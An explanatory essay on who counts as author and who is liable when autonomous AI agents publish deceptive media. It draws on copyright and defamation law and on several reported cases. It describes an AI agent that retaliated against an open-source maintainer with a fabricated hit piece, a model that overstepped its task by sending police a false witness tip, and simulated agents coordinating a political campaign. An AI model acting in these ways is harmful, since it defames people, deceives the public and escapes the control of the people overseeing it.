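# Who counts as the author when autonomous AI agents produce deceptive media

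## What does it mean to be the author of a message?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps and can take actions such as posting, emailing or opening accounts. AI agents sometimes publish deceptive media, meaning text, images, audio or video that tends to give people a false belief about the world, a person or who is speaking, whether or not anyone intended it. Law and ethics usually begin with an author, someone who composed the message, meant it and has to answer for it. When an AI agent both composes and posts the message, there may be no single person who fits that description.

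Suppose a kettle seller sets up an AI agent, gives it a login for a shopping site and types "promote the product". The agent searches the site, finds that kettles with positive reviews sell better, and posts one. The review is written as if by a night nurse in Leeds who has used the kettle for two years and would not be without it, but no such nurse exists. The seller did not ask for a testimonial and has not read the one the agent posted.

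Asking who wrote the review can mean several things, because the word "author" can refer to at least five roles. It can mean whoever composes the words, whoever puts them forward as what they believe, whoever publishes them, whoever owns them or gets credit for them, or whoever answers for any harm they do. In defamation law, communicating a statement to one person other than its subject is enough to publish it. A blogger who posts on her own site under her own name fills all five roles, which is why the word rarely causes confusion.

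People split these jobs long before AI. When a minister reads out a speech that an aide drafted, the aide composed it, the minister means it and answers for it, and a broadcaster publishes it. This causes no confusion because we know who does each job. In the kettle case, some of the jobs have no clear holder. A model composed the review, and the AI agent published it through the seller's account. Nobody meant the part about two years of night shifts, because nobody had worked them. The credit goes to an imaginary nurse, and the question of who answers for the review is still open.

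### Goffman's three roles

The sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) similarly divided the everyday idea of a speaker into three roles in "Footing", an essay in *Forms of Talk*. The animator is the "talking machine" that physically produces the utterance. The author has "selected the sentiments that are being expressed" and the words for them. The principal is the person "who is committed to what the words say". Someone who reads a deposition aloud animates words that she neither wrote nor believes. When a simultaneous interpreter translates a politician's speech, the interpreter is the animator, the politician is the principal, and the author may be a speechwriter.

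Goffman's "principal" differs from the principal in agency law, where a legal agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and is subject to the principal's control. Someone can be the principal of a statement in Goffman's sense without employing anyone.

The animator of the kettle review is the AI agent's posting tool together with the site's servers, which put the review in front of shoppers. The author, in Goffman's sense, is mostly the AI agent, since the seller supplied at most a sentiment (buy this kettle) and none of the words. The principal is harder to identify. The review appears to commit the nurse to its claims, but she is what Goffman called a figure, a character in the world the words describe rather than someone present in the scene where they are spoken. When a friend tells a story, listeners know that the characters' lines belong to the characters. Shoppers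 who read the review mistake a figure for a live speaker, so they would have a false belief about who is speaking even if the kettle were as good as the review claims.

Whether the seller is the principal depends on how the term is defined. Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, defines Goffman's principal as the party socially responsible for an utterance, whereas Goffman himself wrote of commitment. The difference hardly matters in human talk, because people who commit themselves to words usually have to answer for them. It matters a good deal here, because the seller never committed himself to anything about a nurse but may still be responsible for her. Goffman was describing how people talk, and his scheme has no rule for who should be held responsible when different parties fill the roles.

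He also did not have in mind a speaker that opens accounts and picks usernames. Sidnell reports in *Reframing Footing* that the anthropologist Paul Kockelman has suggested extending the three roles from speech to all forms of human action. An extension like this suits AI agents, because registering a shopping account in a nurse's name is an act, and we can ask what carried it out and whose act it was, just as we can with a sentence.

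### The parties and the machinery

At least four people or companies stand around an AI agent, and each has a hand on something different.

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Operator (the kettle seller; many statutes say "deployer") | The goal, the accounts and permissions, the standing instructions, and whether the AI agent keeps running |
| Model developer | How the model is trained, including what it tends to refuse, and the terms on which others may use it |
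| Agent-software developer | The program around the model: which tools it offers, its default instructions, whether posting needs a person's approval |
| Platform (the shopping site) | Who may open an account, and what stays up |
| AI agent | The next step and the exact words, within limits that the others set |

One company may develop both the model and the agent software, but often the developers are separate. *The bot that bit back* (2026), an article from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, describes OpenClaw, software that lets users create an AI agent, give it a personality and goals, and release it to work across the internet with little oversight. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) similarly distinguishes a model, which consists of computer code and numerical values called weights, from an AI system, which is the product that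 incorporates one or more models for people to use.

The model by itself only turns text into more text. The surrounding software makes an AI agent out of it by running it in a loop:

1. The software assembles a text containing the operator's goal, any standing instructions (a file that may set a name, a tone and some rules), a list of available tools, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model takes in that text and generates a continuation. Part of the continuation may be a request to use a tool, such as "search the site for kettle reviews".
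3. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the record.
4. The software sends the longer text back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model generates a message that the task is complete or some limit stops it.

A tool is any function that the software will run when the model's output invokes it, such as a web search or a command that posts a review. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the software saves notes in files and puts them back into the text later. A scheduled task starts the loop on a timer, perhaps at six every morning, whether or not anybody is at the keyboard. By the time the review is posted, the seller's three words may be a tiny part of a text many pages long, most of which came from the web or the model.

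A chatbot may run on exactly the same model. What differs is where the output goes. If the seller had asked a chatbot for a testimonial, the text would have come back to him alone, and he would have had to read it, or at least copy it, before any shopper saw it. By posting it he would have made it his own in a way that anyone can recognise. An AI agent with a posting tool takes away that moment. An agent-software developer can restore it by requiring the operator to approve each post, so the line between the two depends on permissions more than on how clever the software is. (A chatbot's answer to one user can still defame somebody else.)

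### Credit without blame, and blame without credit

American courts have most directly addressed whether a machine can be an author in copyright cases. The leading case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, decided in March 2025 by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system he called the Creativity Machine, which generated a picture titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". When he applied to register the copyright in 2019, he named the machine as the author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a district court and then the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal. The appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a work to be authored in the first instance by a human being.

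Judge Millett, writing for the court, reached this conclusion by reading "author" together with the provisions around it. Copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so an author must be able to own property. The right generally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. Widows and children can inherit an interest in it, and a transfer needs a signature. Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions, while machines "lack minds and do not intend anything". She did not treat any one of these features as essential. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, wrote copyrighted books when the law barred them from owning the copyrights.

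The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, which leaves the ruling in place. The justices could still take up human authorship in another case, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*. Thaler had also argued that he was the author himself because he built and used the machine. The D.C. Circuit did not rule on that argument because he had not raised it before the Copyright Office. It did say that people can hold copyright in works they make with AI, provided that the named author is "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence".

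Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a legal commentary, infers from this that the human-author rule will have little practical effect, since applicants need only name a human. That seems hasty, because naming a human satisfies the *Thaler* ruling, but the U.S. Copyright Office also requires human control over the expression. In January 2025, the Office concluded that prompts alone do not provide enough control with the technology then generally available. To illustrate, it gave a popular system a long prompt for a photograph of a cat in spectacles and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The image included the cat and the pipe but not the finely detailed wood the prompt had asked for. The system determined everything the prompt left unspecified, including the cat's breed and pose, and added a human hand to hold the paper. Running the same prompt again produced a very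 different cat.

The Office does not think that rewriting a prompt many times makes the user the author of the output. It compares this to "re-rolling" the dice, and holds that a user who picks a favourite has accepted the machine's interpretation without authoring it. The Office will recognise a person's authorship of what they add to the output, or of a creative arrangement of it.

By that standard, the seller is far from being the author of the nurse's review, because he supplied only three words. The review has no author, so copyright does not stop a rival from using it to sell a different kettle.

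Someone can still be liable for a message that has no author under copyright law. The reasons in *Thaler* concern property, lifespans, heirs and incentives to create, and none of them bears on who should compensate a person harmed by a false statement. The law also separates writing, authorship and liability when no machine is involved. An employer can count as the author of what its staff write without choosing a word of it, and a newspaper may be liable for a reader's letter in which it owns no copyright. The Copyright Office's point about picking a favourite shows how much copyright and blame can differ. A person who selects and publishes somebody else's sentence gains no copyright in it, but that choice is often the main reason to blame them.

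An operator might cite the Office's reasoning in his own defense, arguing that he can't be at fault for the words when a prompt gives him so little control over them. This argument has some force where a claimant must prove fault, meaning a state of mind or at least carelessness. But the Office was writing about control over expression, and the kettle seller had complete control over whether an AI agent with a login to that site existed at all. HIIG makes a related distinction between content responsibility, which is answering for a particular statement, and system responsibility, which is answering for creating or running a system that can produce harmful ones. The article suggests that system responsibility may fit better where no human decided what the AI agent would say. Otherwise the person harmed may face a responsibility gap, in which a machine has done damage and no human seems to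 meet the conditions for responsibility.

### Can anyone tell the human part from the machine's?

All of this assumes that one can say who contributed what, which Mukherjee and Chang (2025) doubt in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*. They describe AI agents as partly autonomous because a human sets the goal while the software chooses the steps, partly by chance and partly in response to the user's earlier reactions. In their central example, an AI graphic designer adapts to a client's taste while that taste drifts toward the software's output. After enough rounds, a motif in a new design has no single origin. They use the term "unmappability" to mean that in many cases nobody can in practice trace a given element to the human or to the machine.

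Any rule that depends on origin faces a dilemma. A rule that gives weight to the human contribution fails for works in which nobody can find that contribution, while a rule that ignores contributions treats a heavily edited work and a barely touched one alike, even where the difference is obvious. Using both rules would require a way to sort works between them, which would be as contestable as the original question. Mukherjee and Chang therefore propose "functional equivalence", under which the law would focus on the outcome and treat human and machine contributions the same, because the two cannot be reliably distinguished. For liability, they suggest stricter duties on developers and on the organisations that deploy AI agents.

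The argument is strongest for long collaborations, which doesn't describe an AI agent publishing material that no person has read. Mukherjee and Chang themselves accept that attribution would be clearer if autonomy were either negligible or complete. In the case of the kettle review, it was nearly complete, since the seller contributed three words and a login and the machine produced the rest. At least for the wording, less human involvement makes it easier to tell who contributed what.

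They also concede that "clear logs" can make a work separable. The software running the loop can keep such a log because every call to the model has a definite input and output. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies that use AI to write most of their software are already documenting their engineers' contributions because copyright protection is uncertain.

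Logs record who typed what, but they don't always show where an idea came from. Mukherjee and Chang expect an AI agent to adapt to its user in several ways. Some of these use text that could be saved and read, such as earlier conversation or retrieved documents. Others, such as further training on users' feedback, change the model's weights, which makes the source of an idea much harder to trace. It is unknown how often this source is untraceable in real projects. Mukherjee and Chang's examples are hypothetical, and they call for quantitative studies to find out.

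Assigning responsibility may not require tracing where the words came from. Two people who write a defamatory pamphlet together are still responsible for it if they forget who chose which words. For the kettle review, the relevant facts are who connected the account, who typed the instruction, whether anyone had to approve posts, and who left the AI agent running. Those are separate decisions that people made on particular dates, and not knowing who contributed which words doesn't make them harder to identify.

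Mukherjee and Chang give a harder example, in which a hiring AI agent comes to rank down applicants from certain groups. The cause could lie in the training data, the employer's settings or the software's later adaptation. The invented nurse raises the same difficulty. The model may have been prone to fabricate, a default instruction in the agent software may have pushed it that way, or the word "promote" may have been enough. No one could tell which from a log alone. An investigator could rerun the model with each element changed in turn and count how often a fake customer appears. Because outputs vary by chance, the resulting rates would not establish what caused this particular review. The test also works only if somebody kept the model version, instructions and memory files as they were on the day of the review.

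## How much human direction was there in the cases on record?

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Whoever set the agent running says they neither ordered the text nor read it before it was published. Nearly everything on record about the case comes from four posts that Shambaugh wrote as it unfolded, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He is hardly a neutral witness, but he released the activity data he relied on and listed the evidence against his own interpretation.

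### The attack and the operator

The dispute began over a minor speed-up that Matplotlib's maintainers had requested and labelled a "good first issue", meaning a task set aside for newcomers. An account called crabby-rathbun submitted a change on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The blogger Moth reports in *An AI Agent Got Its Code Rejected* that the change replaced one array function with another in three files, and that the account claimed a 36% gain on small benchmarks. Shambaugh closed the submission within 40 minutes. Writing that week, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the code was clearly AI-generated and noticed that the account's profile had a row of the crustacean emoji associated with OpenClaw.

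Matplotlib accepts new code only if a human involved can show that they understand it. Shambaugh had also spent longer writing up this task than he would have spent making the change, because the task was meant to teach someone, and he thought that effort was wasted on an AI agent. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to accept from anyone.

Within hours, MJ Rathbun's blog carried a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post attributed Shambaugh's decision to insecurity and called it discrimination. MJ Rathbun had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons, including "Fight back". MJ Rathbun later apologized, but the attack stayed online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online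 sided with the AI agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog.

Six days after the attack, an anonymous person came forward as the operator in a post on the same blog. They described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an AI agent could contribute to scientific software. They had put OpenClaw on a virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. Its job was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and submit the fixes. It also had to set its own reminders and blog often, which let the operator follow its work.

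The operator's messages, as Shambaugh reproduces them, were mostly five to ten words long. Some were questions, such as "what code did you fix?" When MJ Rathbun reported a comment on its code, the operator had a chance to step in before it replied, but usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After MJ Rathbun reported that people were angry about the attack, the operator wrote "you should act more professional".

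The operator's denial contains a slip. They wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond" between saying that they did not order an attack and that they did not review the post. They almost certainly left out a "not", and Shambaugh reads the sentence as a denial. But this hasty note from an unidentified person is the only first-hand testimony about who chose the words.

The operator also published the personality file of the AI agent, MJ Rathbun, which OpenClaw keeps in a document called SOUL.md. It opened with a statement that the agent was important, followed by "Your a scientific programming God!" Later instructions were to have strong opinions, "call things out", champion free speech, and not "stand down" when right or let "humans or AI" bully it. The section headed "The Only Real Rule" prohibited being an asshole and leaking private information, and allowed everything else.

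Shambaugh was most struck by how ordinary the file is. Getting a model to behave badly usually takes a jailbreak, a prompt contrived to get around its safety training, and he found no sign of one here. The file doesn't mention retaliation or Shambaugh. An operator could honestly say they never asked for an attack, and a critic could answer that an agent with this character, a blog and no supervision was likely to start a conflict with somebody.

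The operator has not explained why they left MJ Rathbun running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down and asked GitHub to keep the account's record public. The account has since stopped posting there.

### Three explanations and their odds

Shambaugh gives odds for three accounts of how the attack came about. The numbers are his judgement, and he offers no formula behind them.

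Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, meaning that the operator did not instruct, review or approve the attack. The best evidence is the account's public activity on GitHub, which he collected using a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had shown him. The account worked at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The code submission, the attack and the apology all fell within this 59-hour stretch, with the attack appearing 8 hours in. MJ Rathbun's posts of about a thousand words came too fast for a person to have researched and written them by hand, and they had the bold type, short lead-in questions and frequent dashes typical of AI text. The operator's post rambled and had spelling mistakes. It also used curly apostrophes where MJ Rathbun's posts used straight ones, as though somebody had written it in a word processor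 and pasted it in.

Within that 75%, Shambaugh considers two explanations. The operator may have written the combative personality largely as it stands, in which case the attack was a predictable result of carelessness. The misspelt lines sound human, and the file included an instruction to notify the user of any change. Alternatively, the AI agent may have developed that personality by editing the file itself. OpenClaw's default file includes the line "This file is yours to evolve", many of the lines read like AI writing, and the operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" and the free-speech line were added. MJ Rathbun had also spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have picked up habits there. Shambaugh suspects a mixture, with the operator writing some lines and the AI agent adding others.

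Shambaugh puts the probability that the operator ordered the attack, or foresaw and approved it, at 20%. The operator could send messages at any point in the 59 hours, stayed anonymous, waited six days to come forward and offered what he calls a half-hearted apology. They may have wanted attention for a supposedly autonomous machine. Money is another possible motive, because somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral, although Shambaugh thinks it was more likely the work of opportunists with no link to the operator.

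The last 5% covers the possibility that a human posed as an AI agent and either wrote the attack or prompted a chatbot for it by hand. Shambaugh's evidence is that nothing like this had happened before, and that people do pretend to be AI agents. He cites an early Tsinghua University study estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. 404 Media, in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, similarly describes a "huge amount of clearly human activity" there.

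The Moltbook study reported that over half the activity on that network for AI agents was really human. This is at least as much a reason to raise the 20% estimate for a directed attack as the 5% estimate for a human pretending to be an AI. Shambaugh points out that he can't tell whether the study's "masquerading" means typing posts by hand or telling an AI agent what to post, and the second would count as a directed attack. Pretending to be a bot for one post on Moltbook also takes far less work than keeping up a stream of code submissions through three nights.

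The activity data is strong evidence that software wrote and posted the text, but much weaker evidence on whether somebody told it to. An operator who typed "write a post about this guy" in the seventh hour would have left the same public record as one who was asleep. Shambaugh has to rely on less direct evidence to tell these cases apart, such as the apology, the absence of further attacks and the fact that the operator came forward. These suggest the operator wasn't a deliberate troll, but they don't rule out a single irritable message telling the software to write the post.

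Other evidence depends on the operator's honesty. MJ Rathbun's blog described the agent's configuration, and the personality file posted there matches the operator's copy except that the last several lines are missing. Shambaugh treats the match as evidence that the agent acted autonomously, but the operator could post to that blog and may have supplied both copies. The only logs are of the agent's public activity on GitHub, so outsiders can't confirm which model was running that night, what the personality file contained at the time, or what messages the operator sent. They therefore can't rerun the same model with the same files to see how often it attacks a reviewer.

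The AI agent's own statements are weak evidence of how much human direction it had. In one GitHub comment, MJ Rathbun wrote that guidance to stop arguing with maintainers came only after the incident, which fits the operator's account. But it also named itself as the one who had deployed it and given that guidance. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against giving it much weight.

Shambaugh has argued throughout that whether a person ordered the attack matters less than people think. If someone did, targeted harassment has become easy and hard to trace. If nobody did, software can attack people who get in its way. That seems right from the point of view of the person attacked. A commenter on his second post objected that the difference matters a great deal, because blurring it lets people pass off deliberate bad behaviour as a machine's innocent error. The objection is a good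 one when assigning blame, because ordering a false attack is different from failing to check a blog, even if Shambaugh's reputation suffers equally.

### Invented quotations under a byline

Edwards and Orland's *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece*, which covered the affair for the news site Ars Technica, attributed fabricated quotations to Shambaugh's blog. One warned that AI agents can research individuals and publish narratives about them "at scale". It was close enough to his real views that most readers would have had no reason to doubt it.

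Shambaugh guesses that somebody asked a chatbot to fetch quotations or to write the whole piece. His site blocks AI tools from reading it, so the chatbot would have produced plausible quotations instead, and nobody compared them with the original. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that the quotations came from AI. Its senior AI reporter apologised and took responsibility.

As far as anyone knows, no human at Ars Technica chose any of the words in the false quotations or meant to deceive anybody. In that respect the episode resembles the operator's account of MJ Rathbun. But it was clear who had to answer for the Ars Technica article, more because it carried its reporters' names and had a publisher than because people knew how the quotations were produced. More than 1,300 people commented on the publisher's statement. Shambaugh regards this as the system working, since readers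 knew whom to be angry with and the site had a reputation to repair. MJ Rathbun's blog, by contrast, had a made-up name, and for six days nobody took responsibility for it.

### A witness who did not exist

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Anthropic was both the model's developer and its operator. The company disclosed the incident on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), without naming the police force. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the force then confirmed the incident.

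The model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic chose neither the site nor what the model should do there. In one run, the page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police ask the public for information, and it had a form for tips. The model filled in and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip from Anthropic's report. Writing as a witness, the model offered information about the case and said, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page did not contain a description of anyone.

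Anthropic's instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything "destructive". These limits were sensible, but they left out the one that mattered in this case, a ban on submitting forms. Whoever wrote the list was probably thinking of damage to websites. A false witness statement does not damage a website, and recognising it as destructive requires knowing what a murder inquiry is for.

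The tip did little harm, mostly because the police site's filter marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

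The extent of human direction is clearer here than in the MJ Rathbun case. Anthropic kept a record of the task and the output, and it had no obvious reason to invent an account in which its own model lies to the police. However, the public has to take the company's word for what the logs contain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that a Claude model under test also went beyond its task and affected outsiders in 9 of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute evaluation.

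### Ten simulated campaigners

Each of these cases involved a single AI system and one or a few pieces of text. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, studied what a group of AI agents might do with a shared political goal. They built a simulated social network modelled on X, formerly Twitter, with 50 accounts all run by the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. Ten accounts belonged to a campaign and were instructed to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign's message and half opposed, with profiles drawn from real Twitter users during the 2020 US election.

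The researchers varied how much information the campaign accounts had. In the first condition, each account had the goal but no information about who else shared it. The second condition added the names of each account's teammates. In the third, the accounts met in a private channel every five steps to review how their posts had performed and to propose tactics, which a separate AI agent condensed into five recommendations. Each condition ran three times for 50 steps.

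| Average over three runs | Goal only | Knew their teammates | Discussed tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign accounts' re-shares that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Share of their comments that went to teammates | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Density of the campaign's internal network (1 means every possible link exists) | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Similarity in which posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
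| The same similarity among ordinary accounts | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Share of original posts on the network with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Orlando and colleagues highlight the second column of results, where knowing who the teammates were produced nearly as much coordination as holding meetings. This suggests that a campaign of AI agents may not need anyone at the centre giving orders, and they present it as coordination without human guidance. However, they state in the main text that the campaign accounts received no explicit guidelines for coordinating, while in an appendix they describe the second condition's prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination" to the first. Some of the increase in coordination between the first two columns may therefore come from being told to cooperate.

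The "goal only" column doesn't have that problem, and its result is more surprising. An account that re-shared other accounts at random would pick a teammate about 18% of the time, because 9 of the other 49 accounts were teammates. These accounts picked teammates 82% of the time without knowing who their teammates were. The secret hashtag is probably the reason. An AI agent told to spread a hashtag will re-share posts that contain it, and ten agents doing this will look coordinated even if none of them planned to coordinate.

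The effect on the simulated public was smaller. Ordinary accounts re-shared each campaign post an average of 0.75 times in the first condition and 1.19 times in the third. Comments stayed flat at about one for every three posts, and the campaign did not reach a more varied audience.

The same model also ran those ordinary accounts, so their use of the hashtag is no evidence that people would be persuaded. Orlando and colleagues also acknowledge that they used a small network, a single model and few runs. A random number generator determined which kind of action an account took at each step, and the model produced the content. A simulation like this can show that a short brief is enough to get coordinated behaviour out of AI agents, but not how many real campaigns work that way, whether a platform would catch them, or how closely a real operator would watch. The researchers wrote no posts,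 but they still supplied the political purpose by telling ten accounts which candidate to promote.

### A scale of human direction

Human direction in these cases falls at different points between dictating every word and supplying only a goal. MJ Rathbun appears three times in the table below because its place depends on which of Shambaugh's explanations is true.

| Direction | What the human decides | Where the cases fall |
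|---|---|---|
| Dictated words | The text itself, which software at most posts | MJ Rathbun, if a human wrote the attack; an unknown share of Moltbook |
| Ordered message | The target and the point, while the model finds the words | MJ Rathbun, if the operator directed the attack |
| Adopted text | Whether to publish what the model wrote, under a human's name | Ars Technica's false quotations |
| Set cause | What to promote, but not the message | The simulated campaign; the kettle seller |
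| Open-ended job | A line of work and perhaps a personality, but no message or target | MJ Rathbun, on the operator's account |
| Bare goal | That the AI agent should find something to do | The Philadelphia tip |

Some placements are debatable. If the operator saw the attack coming and let it go ahead, a possibility Shambaugh includes in his 20%, MJ Rathbun would belong with adopted text. The Ars Technica episode is in the middle because the human involvement came late. Nobody there dictated the quotations, but somebody had the finished text and could have checked it against a public blog post in a few minutes. Anthropic gave its model more prohibitions than MJ Rathbun seems to have had, but the Philadelphia tip is still at the bottom because prohibitions limit what an AI agent may do without telling it what to write.

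The scale also measures direction only up to publication, and a person who gave almost none before then may know a good deal soon afterwards. Whether the operator, developer or platform would be liable in any of these cases can depend on that later knowledge as well as on the original instructions. MJ Rathbun's operator had set up the blog in order to read it, and heard from the AI agent that people objected to the attack. The operator told it to act more professionally and left it running.

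## Does the law on false statements need an author?

If Scott Shambaugh sued over the post MJ Rathbun published about him, his claim would be for defamation, the part of civil law that protects reputation. Each American state has its own defamation law, but a claimant generally has to prove a false statement of fact about them, publication to someone else, fault over whether the statement was true, and harm.

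None of these elements refers to composing the words, so a claimant in Delaware or Tennessee can win without showing who chose them. Delaware's list, which Judge Meghan Adams sets out in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), covers the statement's defamatory character, its publication to a third party, its reference to the claimant, the third party's understanding of it, and injury. Tennessee's list begins with "a party published a statement" and then covers what that party knew or should have found out.

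A court could apply most of this to MJ Rathbun's post without knowing how the text was produced. The post named Shambaugh and appeared on a public blog. Much of it was probably opinion, since calling somebody insecure is a judgement, not a testable fact, but it also presented invented details as fact. Fault is harder to assess, because the operator says they neither ordered the post nor read it.

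Defamation doesn't cover every kind of deceptive media. The kettle review defames nobody, because the nurse doesn't exist and praise for a kettle harms no one's reputation. No one could easily sue for defamation over the tip Claude sent to the Philadelphia police either, because it didn't identify a suspect. Those cases fall under other laws, such as fraud law, most of which require more knowledge or intent than defamation does.

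### Publishing without writing

In *Law Proofing the Future* (Harvard Journal on Legislation), Dickinson (2026) argues that defamation has never required the defendant to have written or spoken the words. The tort rests on "culpability and publication, not human authorship". One of his examples is a 1983 Georgia appeal about a telephone directory that printed a car repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear". The phone company could be liable for words that presumably nobody there had meant to print.

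Dickinson points out that liability for defamation was once strict, so a publisher could be liable without being careless. Under that rule, a post that no one read before publication would pose no special problem, because whoever published it would be liable. The lack of an author became a problem only when courts began to require fault.

Dickinson sees two ways for a model's developer to be at fault today. It may have designed the product badly, or it may have learned that the model was producing a particular falsehood and not corrected it when it could. Eugene Volokh, the legal scholar he relies on here, compares the second to leaving graffiti on your own property after learning that it defames someone.

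Dickinson wants legislators to leave AI to the common law, so he has a reason to find the old rules adequate. He is convincing about authorship. But both of his routes to liability depend on a person who made an error or knew of one, and when an AI agent writes and posts unsupervised, there may be nobody who obviously did either.

Someone could also argue that a statement needs a person to state it. Google didn't press this in *Starbuck*. It assumed for its motion that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams didn't have to decide. A Munich court has ruled that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google shows with its search results, are Google's own words, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*. The ruling is a preliminary injunction, not a final judgment, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its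 AI says*.

### Whose knowledge counts?

A private person who sues usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care over the truth than a reasonable publisher would have. A court can decide this without establishing what anyone was thinking. An operator who gives an AI agent a combative personality, a blog and no supervision may be negligent even if he never thinks about the risk.

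Public figures have to prove actual malice, which the Supreme Court defined in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) as knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Later decisions made recklessness depend on the publisher's state of mind as well, so the claimant must show that the publisher had serious doubts about the truth. The evidence must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than civil claims ordinarily require.

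This test is poorly suited to unread text. Somebody who hasn't seen a sentence can't know that it is false and is unlikely to have doubts about it. If the defendant is a company, the claimant must show that the people in the company who were responsible for the publication had the required state of mind.

*Sullivan* shows how strict that requirement is. The New York Times had printed an advertisement containing errors it could have caught by checking its own earlier news stories. The Court held that the presence of those stories in the newspaper's files did not show that it knew the advertisement was false. Similarly, a model's training data may well contain the truth about the claimant, but nobody responsible for the post has looked for it there.

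The rule therefore favors people who don't check what their agents publish. The Supreme Court partly addressed this problem in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), where it treated deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice, although a mere failure to investigate is not enough. The operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun told it "you respond, dont ask me", which sounds like avoidance. But a person who deliberately avoids the truth must suspect what they would find, and an operator who couldn't be bothered to read the blog may have suspected nothing.

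That would matter less if Shambaugh counted as a private person, and a volunteer code reviewer may well count as one. Shambaugh would then have to show only that a reasonable operator would have taken more care.

### Walters and Wolf River

The leading American suits concern chatbots and search summaries, where one company both developed the model and ran the service. They show how courts approach fault when no person wrote the words, but the courts don't have to divide the blame between an operator and a developer.

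Mark Walters, who hosts nationally syndicated radio programmes about gun rights, sued OpenAI over an answer ChatGPT gave a journalist, Fred Riehl. Riehl had asked for a summary of a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary included an accusation that Walters had embezzled the foundation's money, although he had no part in the lawsuit and nobody had accused him of anything. Riehl thought it looked wrong, and within 90 minutes he knew ChatGPT had made it up.

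The Georgia court at first refused to dismiss the claim, without explanation, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three independent reasons. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her order at length.

One ground was that the answer didn't communicate a defamatory fact. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things, would not have believed the accusation without checking it. This reasoning offers little protection to someone whose AI agent posts in public. For example, shoppers who read the night nurse's review see no warning that software made her up.

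Walters also failed to show fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system that it knew would hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer could not avoid liability however much care it took. Walters needed evidence of the procedures that a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have followed, and he had none. He also did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that because he had not shown negligence, he could not meet the more demanding test of actual malice either. Finally, Walters had conceded under questioning that the answer had done him no actual damage.

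Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it offers few lessons, but he points out that measuring OpenAI against its industry is awkward because a company of its size largely sets the industry's standard. An operator who publishes an AI agent's posts unread could be in a weaker legal position than OpenAI was. Chatbot companies had no settled custom for preventing false answers, but publishers have long had a simple procedure for avoiding false accusations, which is to read the text before publishing it.

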